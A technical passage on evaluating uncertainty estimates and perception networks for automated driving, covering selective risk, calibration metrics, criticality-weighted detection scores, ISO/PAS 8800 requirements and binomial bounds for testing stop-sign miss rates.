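On CIFAR-10, the remaining error rate fell from almost 12% to 2% when the remaining accuracy rate was allowed to fall to 75%. If the network accepted every image at first, about 88% of its outputs were correct then. Removing ten percentage points of errors therefore also removed about 13 points of correct outputs, and the system would need its fallback for the 23% of images it rejected. The selective risk, the error rate among accepted images, would be 2/77, or 2.6%.

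The trade-off was better on the easier datasets. For digits, the remaining error rate fell from 0.3% to less than 0.1% with only a slight loss of correct outputs. These differences often amounted to a handful of images. On traffic signs, ordinary softmax scores did nearly as well as dropout and learned confidence, but the other methods could reach lower error rates. One likely reason is that some softmax errors had confidences above 0.995, the highest threshold tested.

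Several details limit what the ranking shows:

- Learned confidence ran on VGG16, a deeper network, because it worked considerably better there. The results for the other methods come mostly from a simple six-layer network, so the second place of learned confidence on CIFAR-10 may owe something to the network.
- The evidential method did not perform reasonably on traffic signs with either network, and Henne and colleagues left those results out.
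- On VGG16, the dropout passes gave almost identical outputs, and softmax scores were much less useful for removing errors than on the small network.

Both networks are small and old by current standards, and the choice between them already changed how well the methods worked. The benchmark also used ordinary test images from the same datasets, so its error rates don't cover conditions absent from training.

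A threshold is also hard to transfer from one method to another. The ensemble and dropout almost never gave a confidence below 0.2, so a threshold of 0.2 would reject almost nothing. Learned confidence and the evidential network used the whole range of confidence values and often gave low values to correct outputs.

### Results from newer models

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) measured accuracy while rejecting a growing share of uncertain images. Only a few methods beat an ordinary network with softmax scores, and recent methods did not outperform deep ensembles or dropout. Evidential networks did worse because they lost accuracy.

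*Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) applied a similar test to models that answer questions about inputs such as images. It fixed the selective risk at 20% and measured how many answers each method could accept. It also calculated the most that any method could achieve. If a model has accuracy a, a perfect uncertainty estimate would accept all the correct answers, then add wrong ones until they made up a share r of the total:

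$$\text{highest possible acceptance rate} = \frac{a}{1-r}$$

| Type of answer | Perfect estimate | Best real estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 78% | 51% |
| One sentence | 86% | 65% |
| Long | 70% | 36% |

The gap comes from wrong answers that every method rates as reliable. A limit of one wrong answer in five is far too high for most safety functions, and a stricter limit would lower the acceptance rates further.

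The formula separates weaknesses of the classifier from weaknesses of its uncertainty estimate. For the CIFAR-10 result from Fraunhofer, with a = 0.88 and r = 0.026, the highest possible acceptance rate is about 90%, and the achieved rate was 77%. A better uncertainty estimate could therefore raise the rate by at most about 13 percentage points, and a larger gain would require a more accurate network.

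### Averaging over all thresholds

To compare methods with a single number, researchers most often use the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the selective risk averaged over all acceptance rates. A lower value is better.

Traub and colleagues object that this average gives too much weight to a few very confident errors. When the system accepts few outputs, the selective risk is averaged over a small number, so one error can dominate it. Suppose a network ranks 10,000 images by confidence. An error on the top-ranked image adds 1 to the selective risk when the system accepts one image, 1/2 when it accepts two, and so on. Over the whole curve, that error counts about 14 times as much as one in the middle of the ranking.

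Traub and colleagues propose averaging the remaining error rate instead. The most confident error then counts only twice as much as one in the middle. The new area, AUGRC, depends on just two quantities, the accuracy and the AUROC for telling correct outputs from wrong ones:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\cdot \text{acc}\cdot(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})^2$$

For an accuracy of 97% and an AUROC of 0.9, this gives 0.0034, so the remaining error rate averages 0.34% over all acceptance rates. With random confidence scores, the average would be 1.5%. The value always improves when either the accuracy or the AUROC rises and the other stays the same, whereas the older area can get worse.

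This happened on CIFAR-10, where one method had higher accuracy and a better ranking than dropout but a worse AURC. A few very confident errors among the 446 had a large effect on the result, and their images were ambiguous or mislabelled. Switching to the new area changed the top three of 13 confidence scores on five of six datasets.

*Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) recommended the older metric, the AURC, because it shows how much error a developer can avoid for a given number of rejections, which the AUROC alone does not. It also works with losses other than a simple error count. The AUGRC keeps both advantages. The way either metric is implemented can distort comparisons between methods. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found that one implementation of the AURC treated images with equal confidence as if the system could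 accept them one at a time, which added random noise. Another implementation let the risk drop to zero at the end of the curve, which favoured methods that gave many images the same high score.

The area under a curve helps researchers choose a method, but it includes thresholds that no manufacturer would use. For example, a car that rejects 90% of all signs has no useful sign recognition, however few errors remain. Before release, developers therefore need the remaining error rate at the threshold the car will use.

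### Good calibration with dangerous errors

To measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE), the developer sorts the test images into bins b by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with its accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\,\bigr|$$

Here n_b is the number of images in the bin and N is the total number of images. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which here is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one.

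In a hypothetical test, two networks make exactly the same mistakes on 9,900 ordinary signs and 100 snow-covered stop signs. Each correctly classifies 9,780 of the ordinary signs but only 20 of the snow-covered ones, so both are 98% accurate. The first network gives every output a confidence of 0.98. The second gives 0.988 to ordinary signs and 0.20 to snow-covered ones. The confidence threshold is 0.9.

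| Metric | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.0196 | 0.0135 |
| Remaining error rate | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Confident errors on snow-covered stop signs | 80 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The first network is dangerous in snow even though it is perfectly calibrated on the test set as a whole. Its underconfidence on ordinary signs exactly offsets its overconfidence on the rare snow-covered ones. For snow-covered signs alone, its calibration error is 0.98 − 0.20 = 0.78. On the earlier winter route, where one sign in twenty is a snow-covered stop sign, its remaining error rate rises to 5.2% and its calibration error to 0.03.

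The Brier score does favour the second network, because it rewards both good calibration and confidence that distinguishes correct outputs from wrong ones. Traub and colleagues consider this mixture a disadvantage for selective prediction, which depends only on the order of the confidence values. The Brier score also requires probabilities, so developers can't apply it directly to an estimate in nats, such as mutual information.

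In the 2026 comparison of language models, calibration did not separate useful estimates from useless ones. After recalibration, every method had an ECE between 0.11 and 0.13. A constant prediction of the average error rate scored just as well, although a system can't use a constant to decide which answers to reject. The Brier score ranked the methods much as the AUROC did.

Overall figures can hide errors on a rare class, as in this example from medical imaging. In *Not Just How Much, But Where*, Toure and Stephens (2026) graded eye disease in diabetic patients with a Bayesian network, using 30 passes per image. The 39,970 photographs came from three public collections. Overall accuracy was 80%. The two most serious of the four grades require treatment. Toure and Stephens rejected the 20% of images with the highest uncertainty, then counted how many of the remaining serious cases the network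 had classified as safe.

| Score used to reject images | Remaining serious cases called safe |
|---|---|
| One minus the highest class probability | 43.9% |
| Entropy | 40.1% |
| Mutual information | 33.9% |
| Uncertainty about the serious grades | 30.2% |

The score in the last row splits mutual information into a contribution from each class k, using the variance and mean of that class's probability over the passes:

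$$C_k = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[p_k]}{2\,\bar p_k}$$

In the five-member example from earlier, "stop sign" has a mean probability of 0.7 and the other class has 0.3, both with a variance of 0.052. They contribute 0.037 and 0.087 respectively, which add up to the mutual information of 0.124. Dividing the variance by the mean matters for rare classes. A class with an average probability of 0.01 can have a variance of at most about 0.01, however much the passes disagree, so a score based on variance alone would barely change.

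Rejecting images by their uncertainty about the serious grades helped, but the network still classified three in ten of the remaining serious cases as safe. The advantage also depended on how the network estimated uncertainty. With Monte Carlo dropout, this score was barely better than mutual information over the full range of acceptance rates. A related score that also measures whether probability moves between safe and serious grades across forward passes did much better. Developers therefore need to measure confident errors on the dangerous class directly, whichever score they use to reject inputs.

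Sicking and colleagues also point to the expected tail loss, which measures uncertainty quality in the worst cases instead of on average. It can reveal extreme overconfidence that doesn't show up in the ECE, but the developer still has to look at the images to see whether these cases are missed stop signs or misread parking signs.

### Weighting errors by their consequences

Even within one class, some errors matter more than others. Missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane may have no effect, whereas missing a car 10 metres ahead can cause a crash. Ordinary recall, the share of real objects that a detector finds, counts both equally.

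Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, give each object a criticality weight κ between 0 and 1. It combines three values, for the object's current distance, for how close it will pass if nobody changes speed or direction, and for the time until then:

$$\kappa = 1-(1-\kappa_d)(1-\kappa_r)(1-\kappa_t), \qquad \kappa_d = \max\!\left(0,\; 1-\frac{d^2}{D_{\max}^2}\right)$$

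The values κ_r and κ_t follow the same rule as κ_d, with limits R_max for the passing distance and T_max for the time. The developer chooses all three limits. Safety-weighted recall is the total weight of the detected objects divided by the total weight of all real objects. The full formula uses the detector's estimates of position and speed in the numerator, so underestimating a danger also lowers the result.

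Suppose D_max is 20 metres and there are three cars. The first is on a collision course and has a weight of 1. The second is 10 metres away and moving at the same velocity as the test car, so its weight is 0.75. The third is 40 metres away and driving off, so its weight is 0. A detector that misses one of the three has a recall of 67%, whichever one it misses. Its safety-weighted recall is 100% if it misses the third car, but 0.75/1.75, or 43%, if it misses the car on a collision course.

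Ceccarelli and Montecchi compared nine detectors on nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, using 1,500 combinations of the three limits. They ranked the detectors by a summary score that also penalises false alarms. When a detection had to lie within half a metre of the real car, the ranking differed from the conventional one in 567 combinations. With a tolerance of four metres, it differed in 1,425. However, many detectors had nearly equal scores. In one example, the detector ranked first by the conventional score led by 0.837 to 0.835, but trailed by 0.877 to 0.881 after weighting.

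Time to collision, the distance divided by the closing speed, is a common measure of urgency, but it leaves out how hard the car has to brake. For a missed stationary object at distance R, a car travelling at speed v with reaction time t needs a deceleration of

$$a = \frac{v^2}{2\,(R - v\,t)}$$

A car travelling at 15 m/s towards a stationary object 45 metres away must brake at 2.8 m/s² to stop in time, assuming a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. At 30 m/s and 90 metres, the time to collision is still three seconds, but the car must brake at 5.6 m/s².

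*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) scores missed objects by the hardest braking they would require. For false alarms, it multiplies the average braking demand by the duration, which gives the speed the car would lose unnecessarily. One false alarm that lasted 19 seconds would have slowed the car by 7.2 m/s, or about 26 km/h. The paper classes a miss as critical if it requires braking of at least 4 m/s², and a false alarm as critical if it would slow the car by at least 2.5 m/s. Depending on the detector, dataset and type of error, 65% to 93% of errors stayed below these thresholds.

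The table gives the results for cars on nuScenes. Each error is one object, followed over time.

| Detection system | Missed cars | Critical misses | Phantom cars | Critical phantoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 3,252 | 696 | 36,239 | 4,816 |
| CenterPoint | 3,554 | 764 | 40,172 | 3,468 |
| BEVFusion | 3,865 | 919 | 3,440 | 454 |

BEVFusion, which combines a laser scanner with cameras, makes by far the fewest errors in total but has more critical misses than either of the other two systems. An overall error count would therefore favour the system that overlooks dangerous cars most often. All three systems used the same detection threshold of 0.1, even though their confidence scores are not comparable, so a lower threshold for BEVFusion might reduce its misses but produce more phantoms.

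Other metrics also account for the harm a collision would cause. *EPSM* (2025) combines criticality with severity, which depends on factors such as speed, age and type of object and is based on a large dataset of real pedestrian accidents. It defines a circular zone around each pedestrian, with a radius equal to the distance the person would walk in four seconds, so the zone is 12 metres wide for someone walking at 1.5 m/s. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger et al., 2025) likewise combines velocity, orientation, distance, size and potential damage into a single score.

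All these metrics also need a rule for what counts as an error. Kaul and colleagues match a detection to a real object if their centres are within two metres. A detection that is 2.1 metres off counts as a miss and may receive a high braking score, even though a real car could cope with it. The same problem arises in medicine. *Rethinking Correctness for Uncertainty Estimation in Clinical Prediction with Vision-Language Models* (2026) evaluated 23,254 predictions under three definitions of a correct answer. On one dataset, changing the definition reversed the ranking of two uncertainty methods.

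### The judgement in the weights

Critics can object that a weighted metric makes opinions look like measurements. Someone has to decide how quickly importance falls with distance, or how many phantom objects are as bad as one missed pedestrian. A manufacturer could choose weights that favor its own detector.

The published metrics support this objection. In Ceccarelli and Montecchi's formula, a car heading straight for the test car gets the full weight of 1, however slowly it approaches. But a car 18 metres ahead, moving at the same speed as the test car, gets 0.19 if D_max is 20 metres, although failing to detect it could be fatal if it brakes. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024), which uses the same model, describes the weight as a linear combination of the three values, whereas the original formula uses multiplication. For the car 10 metres away with the same velocity as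 the test car, a simple average would reduce the weight from 0.75 to 0.25.

Kaul and colleagues' results depend even more on how they filter objects before scoring. Their standard filter keeps every object that could collide with the test car, without considering lanes or road boundaries, and leaves 2,946 critical misses of cars and trucks on nuScenes. A stricter filter, which follows only one predicted path for each vehicle, leaves 47. About 90% of the critical missed cars under the standard filter were outside the test car's path. The stricter filter removes many of these cases but can overlook collisions that a later change of direction would cause. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend their scores for finding errors worth investigating, but not for certifying a system.

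The main reply is that unweighted metrics also involve a judgement. Ordinary recall gives every object a weight of 1, so a distant parked car counts as much as one directly ahead. Few engineers would defend that choice. When weights are explicit, other people can examine them and developers can repeat the evaluation with different values. Ceccarelli and Montecchi repeated theirs this way, and they recommend setting the limits from the application's requirements before selecting the detector with the best score. This order makes it harder to pick weights that favour a particular product.

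Physical units also make the judgement easier to check. An engineer can compare a braking demand of 5.6 m/s² with what the brakes can deliver on a wet road, but cannot do this with a criticality of 0.75. However, this does not justify combining everything into one score, because many harmless detections can then offset a dangerous miss.

*Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) reports recall separately for objects that pose an imminent risk of collision, objects that could collide with the car, and all others. Suppose a detector finds 8 of 10 objects in the first group and all 990 in the other two. Its overall recall is 99.8%, but its recall for imminent risks is 80%. Reporting the groups separately keeps the many detections of less dangerous objects from hiding the two misses, though the developer still has to decide where to draw the boundaries between groups.

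## How is an acceptable limit derived from a hazard?

A remaining error rate of 0.3% may be low enough for one function and far too high for another. For a network that reads traffic signs, the acceptable rate depends on how often the car meets signs, how often a misread sign leads to a collision, and how severe the injuries are. Safety engineers therefore start from the injuries they want to prevent and work backwards, first to a requirement on the vehicle, then to one on the network, and finally to a metric with a threshold.

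### From injuries to missed signs

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW derived a limit for a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. The derivation starts from how often human drivers cause injuries. In an example with illustrative numbers, accident statistics show 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours of manual driving, a combined rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The limit for the automated system is this rate divided by a safety factor greater than one.

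Each hazardous scenario then gets part of this limit. For short events that demand a reaction, the injury rate is a product of four factors:

$$\lambda_{\text{injury}} = \lambda_s \cdot p_b \cdot p_c \cdot p_i$$

Here λ_s is how often the scenario occurs per hour, p_b is the probability that the system behaves wrongly in it, p_c is the probability that this causes a collision, and p_i is the probability that the collision causes an injury of the given severity.

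Motorways have no stop signs, but the same calculation works for a car in a city. Suppose the human rate is again 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, the safety factor is 1.5, and the manufacturer reserves a tenth of the resulting limit for missed stop signs. That leaves 10⁻⁸ injuries per hour. If the car meets two stop signs per hour, 1% of missed signs lead to a collision and 10% of those collisions kill or severely injure someone, then

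$$p_b \le \frac{10^{-8}}{2 \times 0.01 \times 0.1} = 5 \times 10^{-6}$$

The car may miss at most one stop sign in 200,000. This limit is only as accurate as the estimates behind it. If 10% of missed signs led to a collision instead of 1%, the limit would be one in two million.

Multiplying averages can also give the wrong result when one condition affects several factors, as Werling and colleagues warn. For example, snowy roads might account for 5% of stop signs but 90% of the misses, and a missed sign might lead to a collision in 10% of cases on snow and about 0.5% elsewhere. The averages are still 5 × 10⁻⁶ for misses and 1% for collisions, but the true injury rate is about nine times the calculated one. The remedy is to use cautious estimates or give snowy roads their own scenario and limit.

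A manufacturer doesn't have to set a requirement for every hazard. It can accept a scenario that would use up only a small part of the limit even if the system failed every time. It can also change the product, for example by restricting it to motorways. But human drivers may have fewer accidents in the narrower domain, which would make the comparison with them stricter.

### What the standards ask for

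Three ISO documents cover different parts of this work. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as hardware faults and software bugs. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a perception system overlooks a pedestrian. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), tailors or extends both for the parts of a vehicle that use AI. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study on estimating a battery's charge, developers should first decide where ISO 26262 applies unchanged and where they need ISO/PAS 8800.

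BSI, the British standards body, published *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), an example of how to apply ISO/PAS 8800 to a network that detects stop signs. The example also lists the requirements for each step, and the table shows the main ones.

| Step | What ISO/PAS 8800 asks of developers |
|---|---|
| Requirements on the AI system | Trace each one to a safety requirement from the vehicle level, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of errors, and justify it |
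| Design | Justify that the chosen technology can meet the requirements, and argue that the chosen measures work |
| Data | Analyse how gaps in the dataset could violate a safety requirement, and set data requirements to prevent this |
| Testing | Give every test case a pass/fail criterion, and test the requirements adequately within the specified input space |
| Integration | Confirm that the vehicle-level requirements hold when the AI system runs as part of the larger system |

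Developers must also report back to the vehicle level if the network fails a requirement or meets it for only some inputs. Requirements can change after release too. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) recommends using weaknesses found in operation as one source of requirements.

Two clauses are directly relevant to epistemic uncertainty. Clause 9.5.2 covers deriving requirements "to manage uncertainty", and clause 9.5.5 covers metrics, measurements and the design of thresholds. For the stop-sign network, a requirement derived under clause 9.5.2 could make the car slow down at junctions where the input is unlike the training data. An annex in ISO's draft of August 2024 also lists confidence calibration and uncertainty quantification among the possible training measures, but the annex is informative, so it is not binding.

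ISO/PAS 8800 gives no general figure for acceptable risk. It explains in its introduction that AI has too many uses in vehicles, and changes too quickly, for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low residual risk. It also leaves the analysis of hazards and risks to the other two standards. A developer who has to choose a threshold under clause 9.5.5 therefore needs a figure from the vehicle level, such as one in 200,000.

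Werling and colleagues consider this a serious gap. In their view, ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already broken the vehicle's risk limit down into error rates for the network, while ISO 21448 recommends this step but gives little detail on how to do it. ISO 26262 doesn't help either, because it calls for engineers to correct every error they find, which is impossible for a perception system. BMW and its partners are promoting their own framework, but their criticism agrees with ISO's description of the document's scope.

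The 2024 edition is still the published version, but ISO has listed it as due for revision since 10 February 2026. A numbered series of full international standards is to follow. The committee registered ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, which covers definitions and concepts, as a project on 7 October 2026. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, which covers general requirements, was still at the proposal stage in March. Manufacturers will therefore have to work with the 2024 text for some time.

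### The BSI stop-sign example

In the example, a camera supplies images to a network that draws a box around each sign and assigns it a class. The vehicle-level analysis sets a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Engineers combine this number with the frame rate, the number of detections the car needs before it reacts, and the braking distance. Hawkins arrives at three safety requirements:

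- The network detects a stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, the network correctly reports none with a probability above 99% per frame. Stopping for no reason can cause a rear-end collision.
- The detected position is within 1.2 metres of the true one, so that the car doesn't obey a sign meant for another road.

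A single requirement on the network then replaces all three. Its mean average precision, a score that combines misses, false alarms and the fit of the boxes, must be at least 0.90 for stop signs. Another requirement extends this to varying levels of rain, fog, glare and ambient light, to signs with up to 50% of their surface hidden, and to damaged signs.

Five data requirements follow. The dataset has about 52,000 images in 43 classes, all from German roads, although the car is meant for Britain.

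| Data requirement | How the example meets it |
|---|---|
| Images represent those from the car's own camera | A different camera with comparable performance and the same resolution |
| All signs are found on UK roads | Developers remove the German signs that don't apply in the UK |
| Each box contains the whole sign, even if part of it is hidden | Training for annotators and random checks |
| Equal numbers of images for every sign in the UK regulations | Developers merge rare wildlife warnings into one class and drop surplus speed-limit signs |
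| Images for every viable combination of conditions | Synthetic images make up for a shortage of heavy rain |

The developers start from a network used in an autonomous truck, train many candidate models and select the one with the best trade-off between misses and false alarms. People who took no part in development assemble the final test set and add difficult combinations, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. The car's sensors are particularly weak in fog, so the team adds increasingly strong artificial haze to the images. The selected model keeps a mean average precision of 0.90 up to a haze strength of 0.5.

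The example shows how a test result can be traced back to a danger on the road. Hawkins presents it as an illustration of a single pass through the process, not a complete safety case. But a manufacturer who copied it would copy several weaknesses. The first is that Hawkins never states the permissible number of misses per 1,000 miles, so nobody can check whether 95% of frames is strict enough.

### What a score of 0.90 can hide

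Average precision is the area under a curve that plots precision, the share of detections that are correct, against recall. Two detectors with different curves can have the same average precision. For simplicity, suppose each detector's precision stays constant up to its highest recall.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest recall | 90% | 96% |
| Precision | 100% | 94% |
| Average precision | 0.90 | 0.90 |
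| Can detect the sign in 95% of frames | No | Yes |

Detector A passes the test but violates the first safety requirement.

Precision may not capture the second requirement either, because it depends on the share of test frames that contain a stop sign. If half the frames contain one, a detector that finds 95% of stop signs and reports a false one in 1% of the frames without any has a precision of 99%. If only one frame in 100 contains a stop sign, as is more likely on the road, the same detector's precision is 49%.

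For position error, the score measures how well the detected box overlaps the true one in the image, not the distance error in metres. If the car estimates distance from the apparent size of the sign, a box that is 5% too narrow and 5% too short still covers 90% of the true box, but the car would place a sign that is 80 metres away at 84 metres. That error is more than three times the 1.2-metre limit. Hawkins recognises that developers must link the two measures, and asks them to show that a box with too little overlap violates the limit. For safety, they need to show the reverse, that every box that violates the limit has too little overlap.

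All three problems disappear if developers test the three safety requirements separately and use the combined score only to compare candidate models.

The data have weaknesses that no score would reveal. Removing German signs can't add British signs that Germany lacks, so the network's uncertainty about those is mechanism-reducible and would remain after another 52,000 German images. The stop sign looks much the same in both countries, but British traffic keeps left, so signs and junctions appear in different parts of the image. The listed conditions also form 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, or 74,304 for 43 classes, more than the number of images. Some combinations can't occur, but the dataset can hardly contain all the others. Snow isn't on the list, so a snow-covered stop sign would count as partly hidden if it appeared in the test.

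The haze result is also hard to interpret, because the 0.5 is an image filter setting that Hawkins doesn't convert into metres of visibility or the levels of fog in the requirement. The network is meant to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver, but the example includes no measurements of human drivers.

Finally, Hawkins gives no confidence interval for the mean average precision and no estimate of the network's epistemic uncertainty. A reader can't tell how many stop signs the 0.90 is based on, or whether the network's estimated uncertainty would be high for a sign that was not in its training data.

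### Ten misses in a row

The limit of 95% per frame can be much more lenient than the limit of one missed sign in 200,000 because the car gets several chances to see each sign. At 20 m/s, the car needs about 60 metres to stop with moderate braking of 3.3 m/s². If the sign comes within range at 80 metres, the car has 20 metres, or one second, to recognise it. A camera that takes ten images per second provides ten frames in that time.

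If one detection is enough and each frame fails independently with a probability of 5%, the probability of missing the sign in all ten frames is

$$0.05^{10} \approx 10^{-13}$$

or about one in 10 trillion. This meets the limit of 5 × 10⁻⁶ with a margin of about 50 million. If the ten frames always fail together, the probability is 5%, which is 10,000 times too high. The network detects the sign in 95% of frames in both cases, so the first safety requirement can't distinguish them.

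Independent failures are plausible when the cause changes from frame to frame, as sensor noise does, but a lack of knowledge persists across frames. If the network never learned what a stop sign looks like under snow, it will probably miss the sign in all ten frames, because they show nearly the same thing. A mixture of both kinds of failure is more realistic. Suppose the network misses a small share of stop signs in every frame because it doesn't know their appearance, and misses the others independently from one frame to the next, with an overall miss rate of 5% per frame.

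| Share of signs the network doesn't know | Miss rate per frame on other signs | Signs missed in all ten frames |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 1 in 10 trillion |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% | 4.0% | 1 in 100 |
| 5% | 0 | 1 in 20 |

The result depends almost entirely on the share of unknown signs, which must stay below five in a million to meet the limit, however well the network performs on all other signs. A faster camera doesn't help, because the network misses an unknown sign in every frame.

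The same applies to false alarms. A camera running at ten frames per second, with a false detection in 1% of frames, produces 360 false detections per hour. If these occurred independently, a car that brakes only after at least three detections in ten frames would ignore nearly all of them, because the probability of three or more is about one in 9,000. But an advertising board that the network misclassifies as a stop sign would trigger a detection in every frame, and the car would brake.

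Developers should therefore record one result for each sign the car approaches, as well as one for each frame. They can also add a source of information that doesn't fail for the same reason, such as a map of stop signs. An epistemic estimate may help, but many detectors produce one only for each detected box, so a missed sign gets no estimate. With those detectors, developers would need an estimate for the whole image or for the place where the map shows a sign.

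Independence between sensors needs the same scrutiny. Werling and colleagues give the example of a car that brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of three sensors, a camera, a laser scanner and a radar, detect the person. In 1,000 encounters the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. Allowing for the small sample, the estimated miss probabilities are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is

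$$p_1p_2 + p_1p_3 + p_2p_3 - 2p_1p_2p_3 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-5}$$

Showing this directly for the whole car would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure, so assuming independence reduces the data needed by a factor of 100. But suppose one encounter in 10,000 happens in conditions that blind all three sensors. The failure probability is then at least 10⁻⁴, about nine times the calculated value, and there is a 90% chance that the 1,000 encounters include no such case. Werling and colleagues assume independence in a first analysis and examine shared influences such as weather later.

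### Who decides what is acceptable?

The manufacturer sets a criterion for the whole vehicle when it defines the product, and its safety engineers divide that criterion among the hazards. The engineers who train the network don't choose the limit of one in 200,000. An authority then decides whether to approve the vehicle. ISO/PAS 8800 helps developers argue for what ISO calls the "absence of unreasonable risk", but someone must still judge which risks are unreasonable. Two principles are commonly used to make that judgement.

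The first compares the system with human drivers. Werling and colleagues call it "positive risk balance", which means that switching the system on must reduce risk on average. They apply it separately to light, severe and fatal injuries, so a decrease in light injuries can't offset an increase in deaths. The comparison is easy to understand, and accident statistics provide a number for it.

Critics can object that an average doesn't show who gets hurt. A system that prevents 100 injuries from distracted driving and causes 40 by missing stop signs has a positive balance, but the 40 people might have been safe with a human driver. The result also depends on which human drivers the system is compared with. The average driver in accident statistics includes people who are drunk or tired, whereas Hawkins's "competent human driver" presumably does not. Werling and colleagues count only crashes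 that the system causes, leaving out collisions due to other road users' misconduct that it could not have prevented. A fair comparison has to leave out the same kind of collisions for human drivers.

The second principle is to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable. In British safety practice, this means that even after meeting the limit, a company must take a further measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If a few days of photography in the mountains would clearly reduce the number of signs the car misses in snow, the manufacturer should do it even if the car already does better than human drivers. The principle suits epistemic uncertainty well, because it is often cheap to reduce once developers know where it lies. However, the principle gives no figure to test against, and the company that pays for the measures usually also estimates their benefit.

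The two principles work best together. The human comparison sets an upper limit, and practicability is the reason to go below it. Cost calculations need care because they depend on the risk analysis. In Hansson's shipbuilder example, the low estimate of the lifeboats' benefit was correct only if the risk analysis was right.

Even the human benchmark is uncertain. With 10 deaths in a billion hours, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number is about 5 to 18. A manufacturer that uses 10 as the benchmark without a margin could therefore approve a system with twice the fatality rate of human drivers. The safety factor is meant to cover such errors, so it should be larger for deaths than for light injuries, because the example has only 10 deaths but 750 light injuries.

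## How much testing shows that the limit is met?

A network that misses none of 1,000 stop signs in a test has a measured miss rate of zero, but its true rate may be much higher. A network that misses one sign in 500 on the road has a 14% chance of missing none in this test. The limit of one missed sign in 200,000 applies to the true rate, so developers need an upper bound on that rate and a stated confidence in the bound.

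### The exact binomial bound

Suppose the test signs are independent, come from the conditions of use, and each have the same unknown probability p of being missed. The probability of at most k misses among n signs is

$$F(k; n, p) = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{n-i}$$

The upper bound at 95% confidence is the rate u at which F(k; n, u) = 0.05. At any higher rate, a result at least this good would occur in fewer than one test in 20. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, published in 1934. *Available Guardrails* (2026), a paper on certifying models that may reject inputs, gives a convenient check: u is at or below a limit α exactly when F(k; n, α) ≤ 0.05.

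If the network misses nothing, F reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ, and the number of tests required is

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)} \approx \frac{3}{\alpha}$$

| Test result | Measured miss rate | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 misses in 59 | 0% | 4.95% |
| 0 misses in 29,956 | 0% | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |
| 40 misses in 1,000 | 4% | 5.18% |

The miss rate in the last result is 4%, but this does not show that the true rate is within the 5% limit. A network with a true miss rate of exactly 5% would miss 40 signs or fewer in about 8% of such tests, which is more than the 5% chance of error allowed. With 38 misses, the network would have passed.

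The exact bound matters most when misses are rare. The common shortcut, a margin based on the normal distribution, is zero when there are no misses. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies control policies learned by trial and error, rejects such approximations because their intervals contain the true rate far too rarely when it is near 0 or 1. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) also uses the exact bound, rather than a better approximation called the Wilson interval, because the exact bound guarantees coverage, although its intervals are wider.

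A network that only just meets the limit will usually fail the test. *Available Guardrails* uses the same binomial formula to calculate the chance of passing before anyone collects data. With 1,000 signs and a limit of 5%, a network with a true miss rate of 4% has only a 41% chance of passing, and raising this to 90% would take roughly 3,700 signs. With 29,956 signs and no misses allowed, a network needs a true miss rate of about one in 284,000 to have a 90% chance of passing. That rate is 28 times lower than the limit that test is meant to establish.

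For the stop-sign limit of one in 200,000, the rule requires about 600,000 signs without a miss, or 300,000 hours of driving at two stop signs per hour. A single miss raises the requirement to about 950,000 signs. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same difficulty with rare harmful outputs, for which useful bounds require extremely large samples.

The signs also have to be independent. In the earlier example, 10,000 images showed only 333 different signs. With no misses, 10,000 independent tests would support an upper limit of 0.03% on the miss rate, but 333 only support a limit of 0.9%.

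The 95% describes how often the procedure gives a correct bound, not the probability that this particular network is good enough. A network exactly at the limit has a one in 20 chance of passing by luck. If a team tests 14 such versions, each on fresh signs, the chance that at least one passes is 51%. The chance of a lucky pass also rises if a team keeps adding tests after a miss until the bound looks acceptable. Developers should therefore fix the number of tests in advance and divide the permitted 5% among the versions they intend to try.

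### Wrong labels and use outside the domain

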